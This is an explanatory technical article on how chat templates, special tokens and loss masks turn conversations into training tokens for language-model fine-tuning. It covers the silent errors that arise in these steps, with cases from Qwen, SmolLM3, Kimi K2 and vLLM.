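# Chat-template, special-token and loss-mask errors in language model fine-tuning

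## How a conversation becomes training tokens

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of general text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has not been trained to answer people. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals (an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook). Developers then turn the base model into a chat model by training it on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The task is the same as before. The model predicts what comes next in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the true continuation more probable.

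Before a model can train on a conversation, a template turns the messages into one string, a tokenizer splits the string into numbered tokens, and a mask selects the tokens that the model should learn to predict. Each step takes only a few lines of code, but a mistake in any of them can teach the model something unintended while the training run appears normal.

### From messages to a string

A training example usually starts as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which names the speaker, and content, which is the text. The common roles are user, assistant and system. The system message contains instructions for the whole conversation. A minimal example has two messages, "Hello assistant" from the user and "Hello user" from the assistant.

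The model cannot take in a list of messages because it only continues sequences. Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". A small program called the chat template therefore flattens the list into one string. Developers usually write the template in Jinja, a language for filling text into patterns, and store it alongside the tokenizer. Running the template on a conversation is called rendering.

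ChatML, a format that OpenAI created and many other developers adopted, writes each message as an opening marker, the role name in plain text, a line break, the content, a closing marker and another line break. The two-message example therefore becomes a single string, with the second message directly after the first.

### From the string to tokens

The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, the entries of the model's fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break, and each has a numeric ID. According to *Key Concepts*, the glossary for Alibaba Cloud's Qwen family of open models, the Qwen vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary tokens. Qwen's tokenizer splits " tokenization" into " token" and "ization", keeping the leading space in the first token.

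Special tokens are vocabulary entries that mark structure instead of spelling out text. The two ChatML markers are special tokens, and each takes up a single ID however many characters its written name has. The table below follows the example through the pipeline in plain ChatML. The IDs come from a worked example that a contributor posted on Qwen's model page at Hugging Face. (Qwen3's own template would also put an empty reasoning block, four tokens long, before the final reply. The table leaves it out.)

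| Position | Token | ID | Origin | Label | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn-opening marker | 151644 | template | -100 | 0 |
| 2 | "user" | 872 | template | -100 | 0 |
| 3 | line break | 198 | template | -100 | 0 |
| 4 | "Hello" | 9707 | user's message | -100 | 0 |
| 5 | " assistant" | 17847 | user's message | -100 | 0 |
| 6 | end-of-turn marker | 151645 | template | -100 | 0 |
| 7 | line break | 198 | template | -100 | 0 |
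| 8 | turn-opening marker | 151644 | template (assistant header) | -100 | 0 |
| 9 | "assistant" | 77091 | template (assistant header) | -100 | 0 |
| 10 | line break | 198 | template (assistant header) | -100 | 0 |
| 11 | "Hello" | 9707 | assistant's reply | 9707 | 1 |
| 12 | " user" | 1196 | assistant's reply | 1196 | 1 |
| 13 | end-of-turn marker | 151645 | template | 151645 | 1 |
| 14 | line break | 198 | template | -100 | 0 |

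Ten of the fourteen tokens come from the template. Messages in real data are longer, so the template's share is smaller, but it still supplies every boundary.

The role names in rows 2 and 9 are ordinary tokens. Only their place right after a turn-opening marker distinguishes them from the same words in a message. (The IDs differ from those of " user" and " assistant" in the messages only because of the leading space.)

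Rows 8 to 10 form the assistant header, the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. When someone uses the finished model, the application renders the user's message and appends this header, so the model receives rows 1 to 10 and starts writing at row 11. The `add_generation_prompt` option in Hugging Face's template function controls whether the header is appended. Without the header, according to the guide, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The option stays off in training because the rendered reply already has its header.

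The end-of-turn token closes one speaker's message. Three other special tokens do different jobs:

- The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token stands once at the very start of a sequence.
- The end-of-sequence (EOS) token ends a whole text, and at inference it usually serves as the signal to stop generating.
- The padding token is filler. A batch of training examples has to form a rectangular table of numbers, so the program extends the shorter examples with padding until all have the same length.

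Model families differ in which of these they use. Qwen has no BOS token. Its base models learn a separate end-of-document token, which developers commonly reuse for padding. Because most inference software stops only at EOS, the Qwen team sets EOS to the end-of-turn token. The blog post *Mask Your User Tokens* (2024) works through a conversation in ChatML, the format Qwen also uses, but with a different tokenizer. The resulting sequence starts with a BOS token and has a separate EOS token after the last line break.

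The model uses a token's ID only to look up the token's embedding, a row of numbers that it computes with. Each token also has an output row, which determines how strongly the model scores that token as the next one. A developer who adds the ChatML markers to a tokenizer that lacks them must also add new rows for them to the model, and those rows hold nothing useful until training adjusts them.

### Which tokens count

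The last two columns of the table determine what the model learns. A label is the token that the model should have predicted at a position. Most training code starts by copying the token IDs as labels, then overwrites some of them with -100. This is the default "ignore" value in PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, which most open training code uses to compute the loss. A position labeled -100 adds nothing to the loss or to the gradient, the signal that changes the weights.

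The loss mask expresses the same choice as ones and zeros. A token with a one is a supervised token. Write x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, mₜ for the mask value at position t, and p for the probability that the model assigns. The loss is then

L = − ( Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) / ( Σₜ mₜ )

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each supervised token, given all the tokens before it. It is zero if the model gives every supervised token a probability of 1. If the model gives the three supervised tokens in the table probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is about 0.77.

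*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which describes the training of the Tülu models, gives an early version of this masked loss for chat data. Its formula is a sum without the division. By default, PyTorch divides the sum by the number of positions it did not ignore.

The formula also contains a one-token shift that is easy to overlook. The model outputs its prediction for position t at position t−1, because it must not see the token it is predicting. It therefore predicts "Hello" in row 11 at row 10, the line break that ends the assistant header. This is the first scored prediction, even though the header tokens themselves have no labels. Row 1 has no token before it, so the fourteen tokens yield only thirteen predictions even if every token has a label.

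In the data, each label has the same position as its token, as in the table. *Mask Your User Tokens* explains that the model classes in the Transformers library shift the labels internally. A programmer who also shifts them by hand trains the model to predict the token after next. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a popular fine-tuning tool, loosely describes the targets as the input "shifted right", but the targets move one step to the left, because position 1 has to predict token 2.

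A zero in the loss mask excludes a token from the loss but leaves it in the model's input. When the user's question is masked, the model is not trained to predict it, but the question still influences every prediction in the reply, and training still changes how the model processes it. A separate attention mask controls which tokens the model can read. In the example on Qwen's model page, that mask is one for every token.

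Response-only loss is computed on the assistant's tokens alone, while all-token loss is computed on every token, including those in the prompt. In Flan V2, one of the instruction datasets that Wang and colleagues used, the average prompt is about eleven times as long as the average answer, so most of the terms in an all-token loss would come from the prompt. In ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, the answers are about five times as long as the prompts. In Hugging Face's trainer, the default depends on the dataset's format. The trainer computes the loss on the answer alone for prompt–completion pairs, but for lists of messages the user has to switch on the assistant-only setting.

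Developers also have choices within response-only loss. The table excludes the final line break from the loss, as *Mask Your User Tokens* does, while the contributor on Qwen's page proposed a mask that includes it. This makes little difference, since generation normally stops at the end-of-turn token, before the line break. The end-of-turn token in row 13 matters more because the model learns to stop from it. In longer conversations, a developer can train on every assistant message or only on the last one, and the RLHF Book lists both as common practice.

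The Qwen team declined to build the contributor's mask into its official template. One reason was that the proposal relied on an extension that standard Jinja engines do not support. The other was that a developer may not want to train on exactly the tokens the assistant generated. For instance, they may want to leave out the reasoning block or include the system message. The right mask depends on the purpose of the training, so no template can determine it.

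### Why templates differ

A chat model learns to treat one stretch of text as a request and the next as its own reply because its fine-tuning data marks them that way consistently over many examples. Nothing in its architecture represents a speaker. The RLHF Book suggests observing this learning by fine-tuning a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on a public set of conversations and printing its answers every 50 training steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers concisely and stops.

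Any consistent set of markers would work, and developers have chosen different ones, even for chat models built on the same base model. Mistral's own chat version of Mistral-7B puts instruction markers around the user's message and no header before the reply. Hugging Face's Zephyr, also built on Mistral-7B, starts each message with a marker for its role.

Some templates also add content. A forum answer titled *How do LLMs identify generation start point during fine-tuning?* shows the output of Llama 3's template for one user message and one reply. The output begins with a system message that was not in the input and that gives a knowledge cutoff and a date. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use another format, Harmony, which adds a fourth role, the developer, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*.

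Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), which introduced stored templates, argued that it was too late for everyone to adopt a single standard because several important models had already been trained on different formats. It recommended ChatML for new models and a stored template for all models, so that each model would be distributed with its format.

### Silent errors

That announcement also called the use of a wrong chat format a "silent error". *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which produce exceptions, hangs or memory errors that a tool can catch, from silent bugs, which produce wrong behaviour and no signal. People who fine-tune models also watch the loss, so in fine-tuning a silent error is one that lets training continue, prints no message and leaves the loss falling.

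The conversion steps are prone to such errors. Any list of valid token IDs is an acceptable input, and the loss is defined for almost any choice of labels, so the software raises no exception. Testing the model also helps little, because the model can work correctly even when the batch is wrong. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents automatic checks that need only a model and one batch of data, but checks of this kind could catch only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs from a programmers' forum.

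*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon used to check five newly released models on three training frameworks. It found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. Twelve of the 61 involved tokens or loss masks that differed from the official release, and 11 of those 12 were silent, compared with 21 of the other 49. The counts come from new models on frameworks whose support for them was still incomplete, so they are weak evidence of how often an average fine-tuning run goes wrong. They do suggest that token and mask errors usually occur without warning.

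Errors in how text is rendered can do much more damage than other faults. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 168,574 clinical question–answer pairs in both PyTorch and an independently written framework. Comparing the two exposed 17 faults. A mismatch in text rendering had the largest effect, changing the loss on held-out data by 0.15, roughly 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. This is a single case study.

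Silent errors can enter this fourteen-token example in four places. The template can write another model family's markers or drop part of a message. Even when the template is right, the special tokens can be wrong, for example when the tokenizer puts a second BOS token in front of a string that already has one. A less visible error is in the embeddings, where the marker in row 8 can have the correct ID but an embedding that hasn't changed since before training. Finally, the loss mask can include the user's words or leave out row 13. The labels are still fourteen integers, so the training program accepts them.

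## Training in one chat format and running in another

A developer who fine-tunes a model on conversations in one format usually assumes that the finished model will receive prompts in the same format. Nothing in the training enforces this. Write c for a conversation up to the assistant's turn, y for the reply, and A(c) for the token sequence that format A makes out of c. Response-only fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to lower

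L(θ) = − average of log pθ(y | A(c))

over the training examples. Suppose the application renders conversations in format B instead. Its users then receive replies drawn from pθ(y | B(c)), and the sequence B(c) does not occur anywhere in the loss. Two sets of weights can have the same training loss and still answer B(c) in completely different ways. Validation loss doesn't separate them either, as long as the validation data also goes through format A.

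The model's behavior under format B depends on how far its training generalizes. Much of the training may carry over, because the weights and the user's words are the same in both formats. But the markers that separate the request from the reply are different, and the model learned to answer, stop and refuse with the original markers present. In its 2023 post on chat templates, Hugging Face described this as a distribution shift and warned of "severe, silent performance degradation", but gave no measurements. Later measurements are less uniform than the warning suggests.

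A mismatched chat format often makes a model look weak. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building and training language models, says the model may echo the user, write both sides of the conversation, print role markers, ignore the system message or stop in the wrong place. He also notes that a model can still answer simple requests in the wrong format, so a quick trial may not expose the error.

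### Where the second format comes from

The most obvious way to create this mismatch is to use another model family's template. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) describes the different formats of five popular chat models. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, Llama 3.1 uses headers, Phi-3 uses short role tags, Mistral uses bracketed instructions and DeepSeek's 7B chat model uses the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:". Any tokenizer will accept any of these strings, because it splits markers missing from its vocabulary into ordinary tokens.

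The Transformers library used to cause this error itself because it defined chat formats in the code for each model class. Every Llama checkpoint got the same format, regardless of how its developers had trained it. Stored templates replaced these formats in 2023, but a fine-tuning script can still cause the error. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model on text with "### Instruction" headings, the style of the Alpaca dataset, and publishes it with the original tokenizer. The stored template is still ChatML, so every application that uses it will format prompts differently from the fine-tuning data.

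Hand-written prompts can also cause this mismatch. A programmer who types the prompt as a string has to reproduce everything the template adds, including text that is not in the message list. For example, a string with only the user's message and the right markers would lack the system message that Llama 3's template inserts.

The application can also omit the assistant header. In the fourteen-token example, the prompt then ends at row 7, the line break after the user's message. The turn-opening marker came next in the training text, but its loss-mask value was zero, so response-only fine-tuning never trained the model to write it. The model learned to write only from row 10 onward, and the prompt ends before that. All-token loss would have trained the model to produce the header from row 7, so a model trained that way has a better chance of supplying the missing header itself. Some formats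 have no header, and for those, according to Hugging Face, the `add_generation_prompt` option has no effect.

Whitespace errors are harder to spot. The table below shows the assistant header from the same example, again with Qwen token IDs, with one character changed at a time.

| Assistant header | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| opening marker, "assistant", line break | 151644, 77091, 198 |
| opening marker, space, "assistant", line break | 151644, 17847, 198 |
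| opening marker, "assistant" | 151644, 77091 |

The tokenizer merges the extra space in the second line with the role name and produces " assistant", the same token that appeared in the user's greeting. The sequence keeps its length and the printed text looks right, but the model receives ID 17847 where every training example had 77091, and the two IDs have separate embeddings. The third line lacks the line break, so the model has to begin its reply directly after "assistant", where the training text always had one.

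A space at the end of the prompt causes a different problem. Most common words have a vocabulary entry that includes the space before them. If the prompt ends in a space, it already contains the first character of the next token, and the model assigns an unexpectedly low probability to the rest of the word. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the partial token problem and cites several studies that still find it in leading models.

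The LM Evaluation Harness, a common tool for running benchmarks, puts a space between question and answer by default. According to its guide to chat templates, it drops that space when it applies a chat template. Otherwise it would score the model on " blue", even though a reply in the chat format would start with "blue".

### When the serving engine renders the prompt

Even when a developer publishes the right template, the serving engine, the program that runs the model for users, has to apply it correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a failure in this widely used engine. An engineer ran Kimi K2, a chat model from Moonshot AI, on a benchmark of about 4,000 requests. Many of them required a tool call, a structured message that calls an outside program. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM produced 218. In many of the failures, the model continued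 the conversation in plain text and never started a proper assistant turn.

The engineer then rendered the prompts outside vLLM, using the model's own tokenizer, and sent the finished strings to the engine. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the fault was in vLLM's rendering. For security reasons, vLLM passed a template function only the arguments it declared by name. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` through a catch-all for extra arguments, so vLLM discarded the option without printing an error, and the prompts lacked the assistant header.

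After Moonshot updated the model's files, valid tool calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The header was the main fault, according to the post, but the update also corrected how the template rendered empty messages, so the header doesn't account for the whole gain.

The training code can also depart from the published template. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, the training code often stores the exact tokens the model generated, while the production system renders the conversation again at each turn. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, warns that a mismatch such as a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade the deployed model. The report gives no figures, so this is the engineering team's judgement, not a measured effect. To catch mismatches,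 the team rendered the history with the production template after every generation step and required it to match the stored text exactly.

According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has no Jinja template. Instead, a Python program builds the token sequence directly, so a tokenizer doesn't have to recover the boundaries from a string. But vLLM had to implement this renderer in both its Python and Rust front ends, so several programs now have to produce the same tokens.

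It is hard to say how often serving engines get the template wrong. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, come closest to a count. They searched the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, another popular engine, for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage". They found 90 silent errors and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. They sorted the causes into four classes:

| Cause | Share |
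|---|---|
| Logic of the serving framework | 30.6% |
| Model implementation, including wrong parameters and chat templates | 25.5% |
| Low-level GPU routines | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

Template errors share the second class with misconfigured parameters and mistakes in the code for the model's architecture, so their share is at most a quarter and probably much smaller. The search may also miss some template errors, because a user who gets poor answers from a badly formatted prompt may blame the model instead of reporting a bug in the engine. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score from a model whose text still looked reasonable.

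Gu and colleagues also built a tool that runs the same prompts through a suspect engine and a trusted one and looks for the first component whose outputs diverge. It diagnosed four new errors, one of which was a missing BOS token in the prompt that lowered Gemma 3's score on grade-school maths problems. This kind of comparison can find a template error only if the trusted engine renders the prompt correctly.

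### Measured effects on capability

Early research on prompt formats studied wording and punctuation. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reviews this work, which found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, varied by as much as 23% in either direction for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and larger models were no steadier. These studies varied the content of the prompt, so they do not show how using the wrong chat template affects a model.

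*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on the same problems in three formats. The "R1 template" is a paragraph of plain English describing a conversation in which the assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. The Qwen template is ChatML with a short system message. The third format is the question alone. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five maths benchmarks.

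| Format | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |

On MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, the 7B model scored 69.0 with the bare question and 0.0 with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions and answers joined without any markers. If so, the bare question was these models' format A.

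The same R1 template helped other base models. Liu and colleagues had a second model judge whether each reply to 500 maths questions tried to answer the question or only continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with the R1 template than without it, while the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template. The damage therefore comes from the combination of model and template.

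The experiment is limited evidence about fine-tuning because it used base models, which no one had deliberately trained in a chat format, and because its templates differ in their instructions as well as their markers. A direct test would fine-tune one model in format A and score it in both A and B, but none of the studies in this section does that. Tran and Dang's clinical fine-tuning case is closer, but they measured loss, not the quality of answers.

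Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with RL in each format. All three versions reached about 40%, although the R1 version needed a broad set of questions to do so. Much of the apparent learning under the R1 template only recovered an ability that the model had already shown on bare questions.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) found a similar effect in a model whose template has thinking and no-thinking modes. It measured the share of maths problems that the model solved, with sound reasoning, at least once in 192 attempts. RL appeared to raise this share a lot compared with the starting model in no-thinking mode. Compared with the starting model in thinking mode, one RL version scored 10 percentage points higher (interval 0 to 20) and another 2 points higher (−12 to 14), but neither difference was statistically significant. A team that tests its starting model in an unsuitable format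 can easily credit its training with a gain that came from the format.

In some tests, however, models scored lower with their native chat format than without it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. Adding the model's own chat template lowered the accuracy of all six. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's native format with Alpaca's headings. On TRACE-8, a set of eight tasks, the score was 0.31 with Alpaca's headings and 0.21 with the native format. The gaps were largest on tasks that call for structured output, such as code completion. On a second set of 19 tasks, the overall scores were about equal, at 0.34 with Alpaca's headings and 0.35 with the native format.

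These results are consistent with the mechanism, because fine-tuning in format A shapes how the model behaves in A but doesn't guarantee that A will score highest on every benchmark. A worked example followed by a new question resembles ordinary text that a model can continue, and a benchmark scored on short, exact answers may penalize a conversational reply. When the formats don't match, developers can no longer be sure that the model will behave as they trained it to. That matters more than a few points on a maths test for an application that depends on tool calls or on stopping at the right place.

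### What models tolerate

Chat models perform surprisingly well when the text inside a message is split into tokens in an unusual way. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but other splits spell out the same characters. The word " cat" can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or four single characters. Zheng and colleagues gave three chat models prompts split at random or into single characters, and compared their scores on 20 benchmarks with those from normally split prompts.

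| Model | Score kept, random split | Score kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

All three models kept more of their score when they wrote a free-form answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a longer answer helps because the model generates normal tokens, so it soon has familiar text to continue from.

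Base models lacked this tolerance and produced garbled words when given single-character prompts. To find the source of the tolerance, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of words in its replies that were common English words. The share was 0.786 with the usual chat template. The tolerance also appeared with a simple "Question: … Answer:" format and with all-token loss. The share fell to 0.07 when nothing separated the instruction from the response. The model could handle strange text in the request only if it had learned a clear boundary between the request and the reply.

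This suggests why some one-character errors do much more harm than others. User messages in the training data vary widely and include typos, so the model has been trained on odd tokens inside them. The boundary consists of the same few tokens in every example, so the model has not been trained on any variation there. An error in the assistant header, or in the whitespace next to it, changes those tokens.

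Average scores can also hide failures on particular requests. Sadrieh tested four models on differently worded prompts and found that 54% of the variation on individual examples came from which wording was paired with which example. No wording was reliably good or bad. A format change can therefore break some requests and fix others without changing the average score.

Tolerance of unusual token splits also differs between languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that these splits do more harm in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces, so a test in English can understate the problem. In the same study, fine-tuning on text split in many different ways made models more tolerant, even in other languages when the training text was all English. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added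 matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

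## Templates that drop or rewrite parts of the conversation

A training example can have the right markers in the right places and still lack content from the dataset. A template prints only the fields that its author wrote code for, and it raises no error when it omits the rest. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained its small model SmolLM3, includes a demonstration template that handles only user and assistant messages, so it would omit any system message. The playbook also describes a real training run in which every example lost its system message, but the fault there was in the data, not the template.

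### How SmolLM3 lost its system messages

SmolLM3 is a hybrid reasoning model, meaning it can either write out its reasoning before a reply or answer directly. Its training data kept each system prompt outside the list of messages, in a template argument called `custom_instructions`. The template prints this text in the system turn, below the date and the reasoning mode. If it receives no system prompt, it prints the default "You are a helpful AI assistant named SmolLM, trained by Hugging Face."

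A bug in the data-processing code set `custom_instructions` to None in every training example, so every example got the default instructions. In one example, the system prompt should have been "You are a vampire technologist". The user asks for help setting up an iPhone, and the assistant answers as a vampire. The bug replaced that system prompt with a description of a helpful assistant named SmolLM but left the vampire's answer unchanged.

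This affected a large part of the data. Of the 96,555 examples in the mixture, 33,997 came from SystemChats, a dataset in which the system prompt gives the assistant a persona, and 27,436 came from a version of SystemChats with reasoning added. Together they made up 64% of the examples.

To see what the model learned instead, write s for the intended system prompt, x for the conversation so far and y for the reply. The team wanted the model to learn p(y | s, x). Once the same default d has replaced every s, the closest fit to the data is an average over the personas:

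p(y | d, x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | s, x)

Here p(s | x) is the share of training examples with conversation x that originally had prompt s. A model that fits this average will sometimes play a vampire without being asked, because the training text includes vampire replies without the prompts that requested them. It also gets no practice in following persona prompts, because the training text contains none.

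Hugging Face observed both effects in its model, which ignored the system message and tended to switch character at random in the middle of a conversation. The formula explains the unrequested personas better than the switching. Earlier replies usually reveal the persona, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would stay in character. But this model was an early 3-billion-parameter baseline trained for one pass over the data, so its fit was probably far from perfect.

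The team's benchmarks covered maths, code, science questions, instruction following, tool use and several other skills, and the scores looked fine. Staff noticed the bug only when they chatted with the model and asked it to be a pirate. Fixing the bug changed none of the scores, so the benchmarks could not have revealed it. None of them tested personas, and even IFEval, the instruction-following test, puts its instructions in the user's message. A system prompt can also contain safety rules, which the same bug would delete without warning.

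The default prompt made the loss harder to see, because a printed training example would still have contained a well-formed system turn. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's template also has a default system prompt, while Qwen3's has none. If a system message is lost with Qwen3, a printed example will show no system turn.

### Reasoning that disappears from earlier turns

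Some templates delete text on purpose. When Qwen3 reasons, it writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag before its reply. Each time Qwen3's template renders a conversation, it finds the latest message that a user wrote, skipping tool results, which Qwen3 also places in user turns. It keeps the reasoning after that message and removes all earlier reasoning. For a conversation with three questions, the result is as follows.

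| Turn | In the dataset | After rendering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | question, reasoning, reply | question, reply |
| 2 | question, reasoning, reply | question, reply |
| 3 | question, reasoning, reply | question, reasoning, reply |

Dropping old reasoning makes sense when people use the model. Hugging Face explains that this reasoning takes up space and can carry over into a new task. The template keeps reasoning about the current question while the model works through a series of tool calls.

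In training, however, a developer usually renders the whole conversation once and computes the loss on every assistant message. The training text then lacks the first two reasoning passages, so the model is trained to answer the first two questions immediately, even though the dataset contains reasoning for both.

For Qwen3, the stripped turns don't match the format the model uses to answer without reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers kept an empty reasoning block in non-thinking examples for consistency, but a stripped turn has no block. The report also describes two flags, /think and /no_think, that users can add to a message to switch reasoning on or off. The template deletes the reasoning but leaves the flag, so a first message ending in /think is followed by a reply without reasoning, which teaches the model to disregard the flag.

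Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025), in *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning*, write out the loss that would match how such a model is used. With h for a user's message, t for the reasoning and r for the reply, a conversation of N turns should contribute

L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ, rᵢ | h₁, r₁, …, hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ₋₁, hᵢ)

where i runs from 1 to N. Each turn's reasoning is something to predict, but it is absent from the context of every later turn. A single ordinary rendering can't satisfy both conditions, because t₁ is either in the text or not. The table compares the available compromises with this target.

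| Method | Trains on earlier reasoning | Later turns see earlier reasoning | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock template, whole conversation | no | no | one |
| One example per turn | yes | no | one per turn |
| Keep all reasoning | yes | yes | one |
| Duplicate the replies | yes | no | one, longer |
| *Target, from the formula* | *yes* | *no* | |

The second method is the simplest correct one. For each assistant message, the developer renders the conversation up to and including that message as a separate training example and computes the loss only on that message. The drawback is that the model processes the early turns repeatedly.

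Goru and colleagues propose the fourth method to avoid that extra computation. They put each reply into the sequence twice, but only the first copy can attend to the reasoning and counts toward the loss. Of the two copies, later turns can attend only to the second. Token positions are renumbered so that the second copy comes directly after the question. They estimate that running time grows with the square of the number of turns, compared with the cube when each turn is a separate training example. The method needs a custom attention mask, which complicates a standard training pipeline.

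The SmolLM3 team chose the third method. It liked most of Qwen3's template but wrote its own because it concluded that the model needed to see reasoning in every turn during training. Goru and colleagues call this kind of single-pass training incorrect, since the model learns to rely on earlier reasoning that it won't have later. Their objection applies only if the application deletes that reasoning. If the serving template also keeps it, the prompts match the training format but are longer. The playbook reports no direct comparison of the two choices, so we can't tell from it how much harm the mismatch does.

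SmolLM3's training shows that models don't learn to reason in later turns by themselves. Almost all the reasoning examples in its first training mixture consisted of one question and one answer. When the team tested switching reasoning on and off during a conversation, the model failed badly at switching it on after the first turn. The team then built a dataset, IFThink, by expanding single instructions into multi-turn exchanges with reasoning in every turn, and adding it improved the results dramatically. Qwen3's stock template would have deleted all of that reasoning except in the last turn of each example.

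Newer Qwen templates let the developer choose whether to keep reasoning from earlier messages. SGLang's documentation lists this option for Qwen3.6, and the settings in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) include a `preserve_thinking` argument for Qwen3.8. The option helps only if training and serving use the same value. Software can easily drop such an argument before it reaches the template, as vLLM did with the one that adds Kimi K2's assistant header.

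### When a new message changes old tokens

Deleted reasoning is one case of a more general problem, in which adding a message changes how the template renders earlier messages. A template that never does this is prefix-preserving. If R(m₁, …, mₖ) is the token sequence for the first k messages, then for any new message mₖ₊₁, R(m₁, …, mₖ, mₖ₊₁) must begin with exactly that sequence.

Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, part of the documentation for the fine-tuning library TRL, gives an example in which Qwen3 fails. A user asks "What is 2 * 3?", and the assistant calls a multiplication tool. The program renders these two messages, then adds the tool's result and renders all three.

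| Part of the text | Two messages | Three messages |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | present | present |
| Assistant header | present | present |
| Empty reasoning block | present | missing |
| Call to the multiplication tool | present | present, four tokens earlier |
| Tool's result, 6 | not yet added | present |

A single condition in the template causes this. If an assistant message after the latest user question has no reasoning, the template prints an empty reasoning block for it only when it is the last message in the conversation. Once the tool's result follows that message, the template omits the block.

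Training code for agents, models that work through a task with tools, often depends on the prefix staying the same. To find the tokens that wrap a tool's result, TRL renders a dummy conversation with and without the result. It counts the tokens in the version without the result and removes that many from the start of the other, which should remove their shared beginning. In the Qwen3 example, adding the result shortens the earlier part by four tokens, so the cut comes four tokens too late. The model would then receive a tool result without the turn-opening marker, role name and line break that should introduce it.

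Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) ran this comparison on 19 model families, and only Qwen3 failed. The test adds just a tool result, so a template can pass and still delete old reasoning when the next user message arrives. The article notes that its method allows this.

User messages appear in the middle of tasks more often than one might expect. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about the reinforcement learning framework Miles, notes that the agent program Terminus-2 passes terminal output to the model as user messages. Other programs send a user message such as "Parse failed" to make the model try again. The default Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates delete the reasoning before each of these messages, even though the task is still going on.

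In reinforcement learning, the training program should evaluate each token in the same context in which the model generated it. If the template has since deleted part of that context, the program calculates the token's probability from a different text, and the update can push the model in the wrong direction. The program could start a new training example each time the template breaks the prefix, but that requires much more computation. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which introduces a software library for this problem, gives the example of a task with five turns. If every turn breaks the prefix, the five training examples contain one, two, three, four and five turns, so the model processes fifteen turns of text instead of five.

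### Tool calls that come back altered

A template can also keep a message but change its text. Tool calls are especially prone to this because software usually stores them as structured data, which the template has to turn back into text. LMSYS describes a model that writes a call without spaces after the colons and commas. The serving engine parses the call, and on the next turn the template prints it with spaces, which changes the tokens but not the meaning. In an example from Prime Intellect, a model writes "false", but its history then contains "False" because the call has passed through Python.

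These small changes matter mostly in reinforcement learning, where the exact tokens count, but a related error can damage ordinary SFT data. Older templates converted a tool call's arguments to JSON even when the dataset already stored them as JSON text, so `{"a": 2}` became `"{\"a\": 2}"`. A model fine-tuned on such examples would learn to write calls in this form, which a tool expecting ordinary arguments may reject. Qwen3's template avoids this by checking whether the arguments are already text.

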